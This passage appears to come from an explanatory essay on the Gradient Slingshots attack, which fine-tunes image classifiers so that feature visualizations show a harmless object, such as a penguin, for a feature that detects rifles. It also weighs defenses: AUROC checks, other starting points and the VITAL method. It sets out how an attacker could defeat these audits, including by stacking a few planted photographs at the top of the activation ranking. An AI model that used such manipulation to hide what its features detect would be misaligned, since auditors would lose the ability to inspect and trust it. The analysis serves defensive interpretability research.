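The check also needs photographs of whatever the feature detects. It worked for the rifle feature because the test collection contained rifles. In a collection without weapons, the top-activating images would be the ones that most resembled a rifle, and the auditor might not be able to identify the feature from them. Backdoor triggers are the extreme case of features missing from the collection, and an auditor who relies on real images to find them gives up the main advantage of synthesis. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes access to data and may work less well on unusual inputs.

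A variant that the paper does not propose as a defense might avoid part of this problem, judging by the numbers in the case study. An auditor who sees a penguin can collect photographs of penguins and measure how well the feature separates them from other pictures. A real penguin detector would have an AUROC near 1, while the manipulated rifle feature has 0.62. This test requires only pictures of what the visualization shows, which are easy to find, rather than pictures of what the attacker is hiding. It would show that the label is wrong but not what the right one is, and it would be of little use for abstract visualizations that match no nameable object.

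An attacker who expects these checks can try to defeat them. Nanfack and colleagues had shown in a separate 2024 AAAI paper that fine-tuning can also manipulate top-activating images, so the July 2024 version of the Gradient Slingshots paper called the defense unreliable. The abstract of the final version instead promises a quantitative demonstration that the defense is effective, but the paper demonstrates this only against an attack that tries not to change how the model responds to real images.

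Preserving the feature's function does not rule out a combined attack. Suppose nine photographs of penguins in a test set of 50,000 ranked above every photograph of a rifle. They would fill the auditor's top nine, but the AUROC for rifles would fall by only about 0.0002, because almost every other photograph would still rank below the rifles. An auditor can make this harder by keeping the test collection private, so that the attack has to work on photographs the attacker has not seen, and by looking far down the ranking.

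### Starting the optimization elsewhere

The attack depends on knowing where the auditor's optimization starts, so one possible defense is to start it somewhere else. In the idealized theory this would work, because the manipulated feature differs from the original only inside the tunnel. An optimization that starts outside the tunnel and never enters it climbs the original landscape to one of the original peaks.

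No one can alter a real network so neatly, because each weight affects the response to many inputs. The published settings suggest the attack reaches well beyond the region used in fine-tuning. For ResNet-50, the slingshot zone has a radius of 0.01. But about 150,000 numbers describe the starting image, and the auditor's program draws each of them from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Together, these deviations put a typical starting image almost 4 from the center. If the code follows the definition in the paper, practically every visualization started outside the slingshot zone, and the Dalmatian still appeared. Starting from a slightly different kind of noise may therefore not be enough to avoid the attack.

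A real photograph would be a more distant and more promising starting point, since the fine-tuning keeps the feature's values on photographs close to what they were. But the result may retain parts of the photograph. If an optimization that starts from a street scene ends with something like a gun barrel over a street, the auditor has to work out which parts activate the feature. Running the optimization from several unrelated photographs and looking for what the results share would help. The attacker could respond by reshaping the landscape around more starting points, but would have to guess which ones, and a larger reshaped region would probably reduce the model's accuracy more.

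Bareeva and colleagues did not test this. Every image experiment for which they list the starting distribution used noise with mean zero and the same small spread, so how well the attack works from other starting points can only be inferred.

### Newer visualization methods

A newer visualization method could also help if it relies less on the gradients that the attacker manipulates. MACO still follows the feature's gradient, and the attack worked against it on one transformer neuron. *VITAL* (Görgün, Fischer and Schiele, 2025) describes a method that also starts with a noisy image, but makes the image's activations resemble those of real photographs instead of only maximizing one feature's value.

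For a class neuron, the method runs random photographs of that class through the network. At several depths, it sorts the activation values of the photographs and of the synthetic image, then adjusts the synthetic image to bring the two sorted lists closer together. A hidden neuron has no class, so the method uses crops from the neuron's top-activating images. It also weights the activations by how much they contribute to the neuron, which it estimates with layer-wise relevance propagation.

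This ought to make Gradient Slingshots less effective. The gradient of one feature near the starting point no longer determines how the image develops, and for the rifle feature, photographs of rifles would guide the method. But the method would inherit the weaknesses of top-activating images, because it needs a suitable dataset and an attacker who manipulates the ranking of photographs also manipulates the visualization. The fine-tuning may also have disturbed the network's other activations on noisy images, which could affect the early steps.

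Görgün and colleagues compared their method with Fourier-based visualization, MACO and the older DeepInversion on five architectures. They compared image quality on ordinary pretrained networks and did not test resistance to manipulation. Bareeva and colleagues attacked two of these architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32, so a direct test would need little additional setup.

The evaluation of *VITAL* also included user studies, in which people found its images more interpretable than those of the other methods. In one task, participants saw only a visualization and described it in writing, and the researchers scored how close each description came to the correct label. Repeating this task with visualizations from the altered weapon detector would measure how many people write "penguin" for a feature that detects assault rifles.
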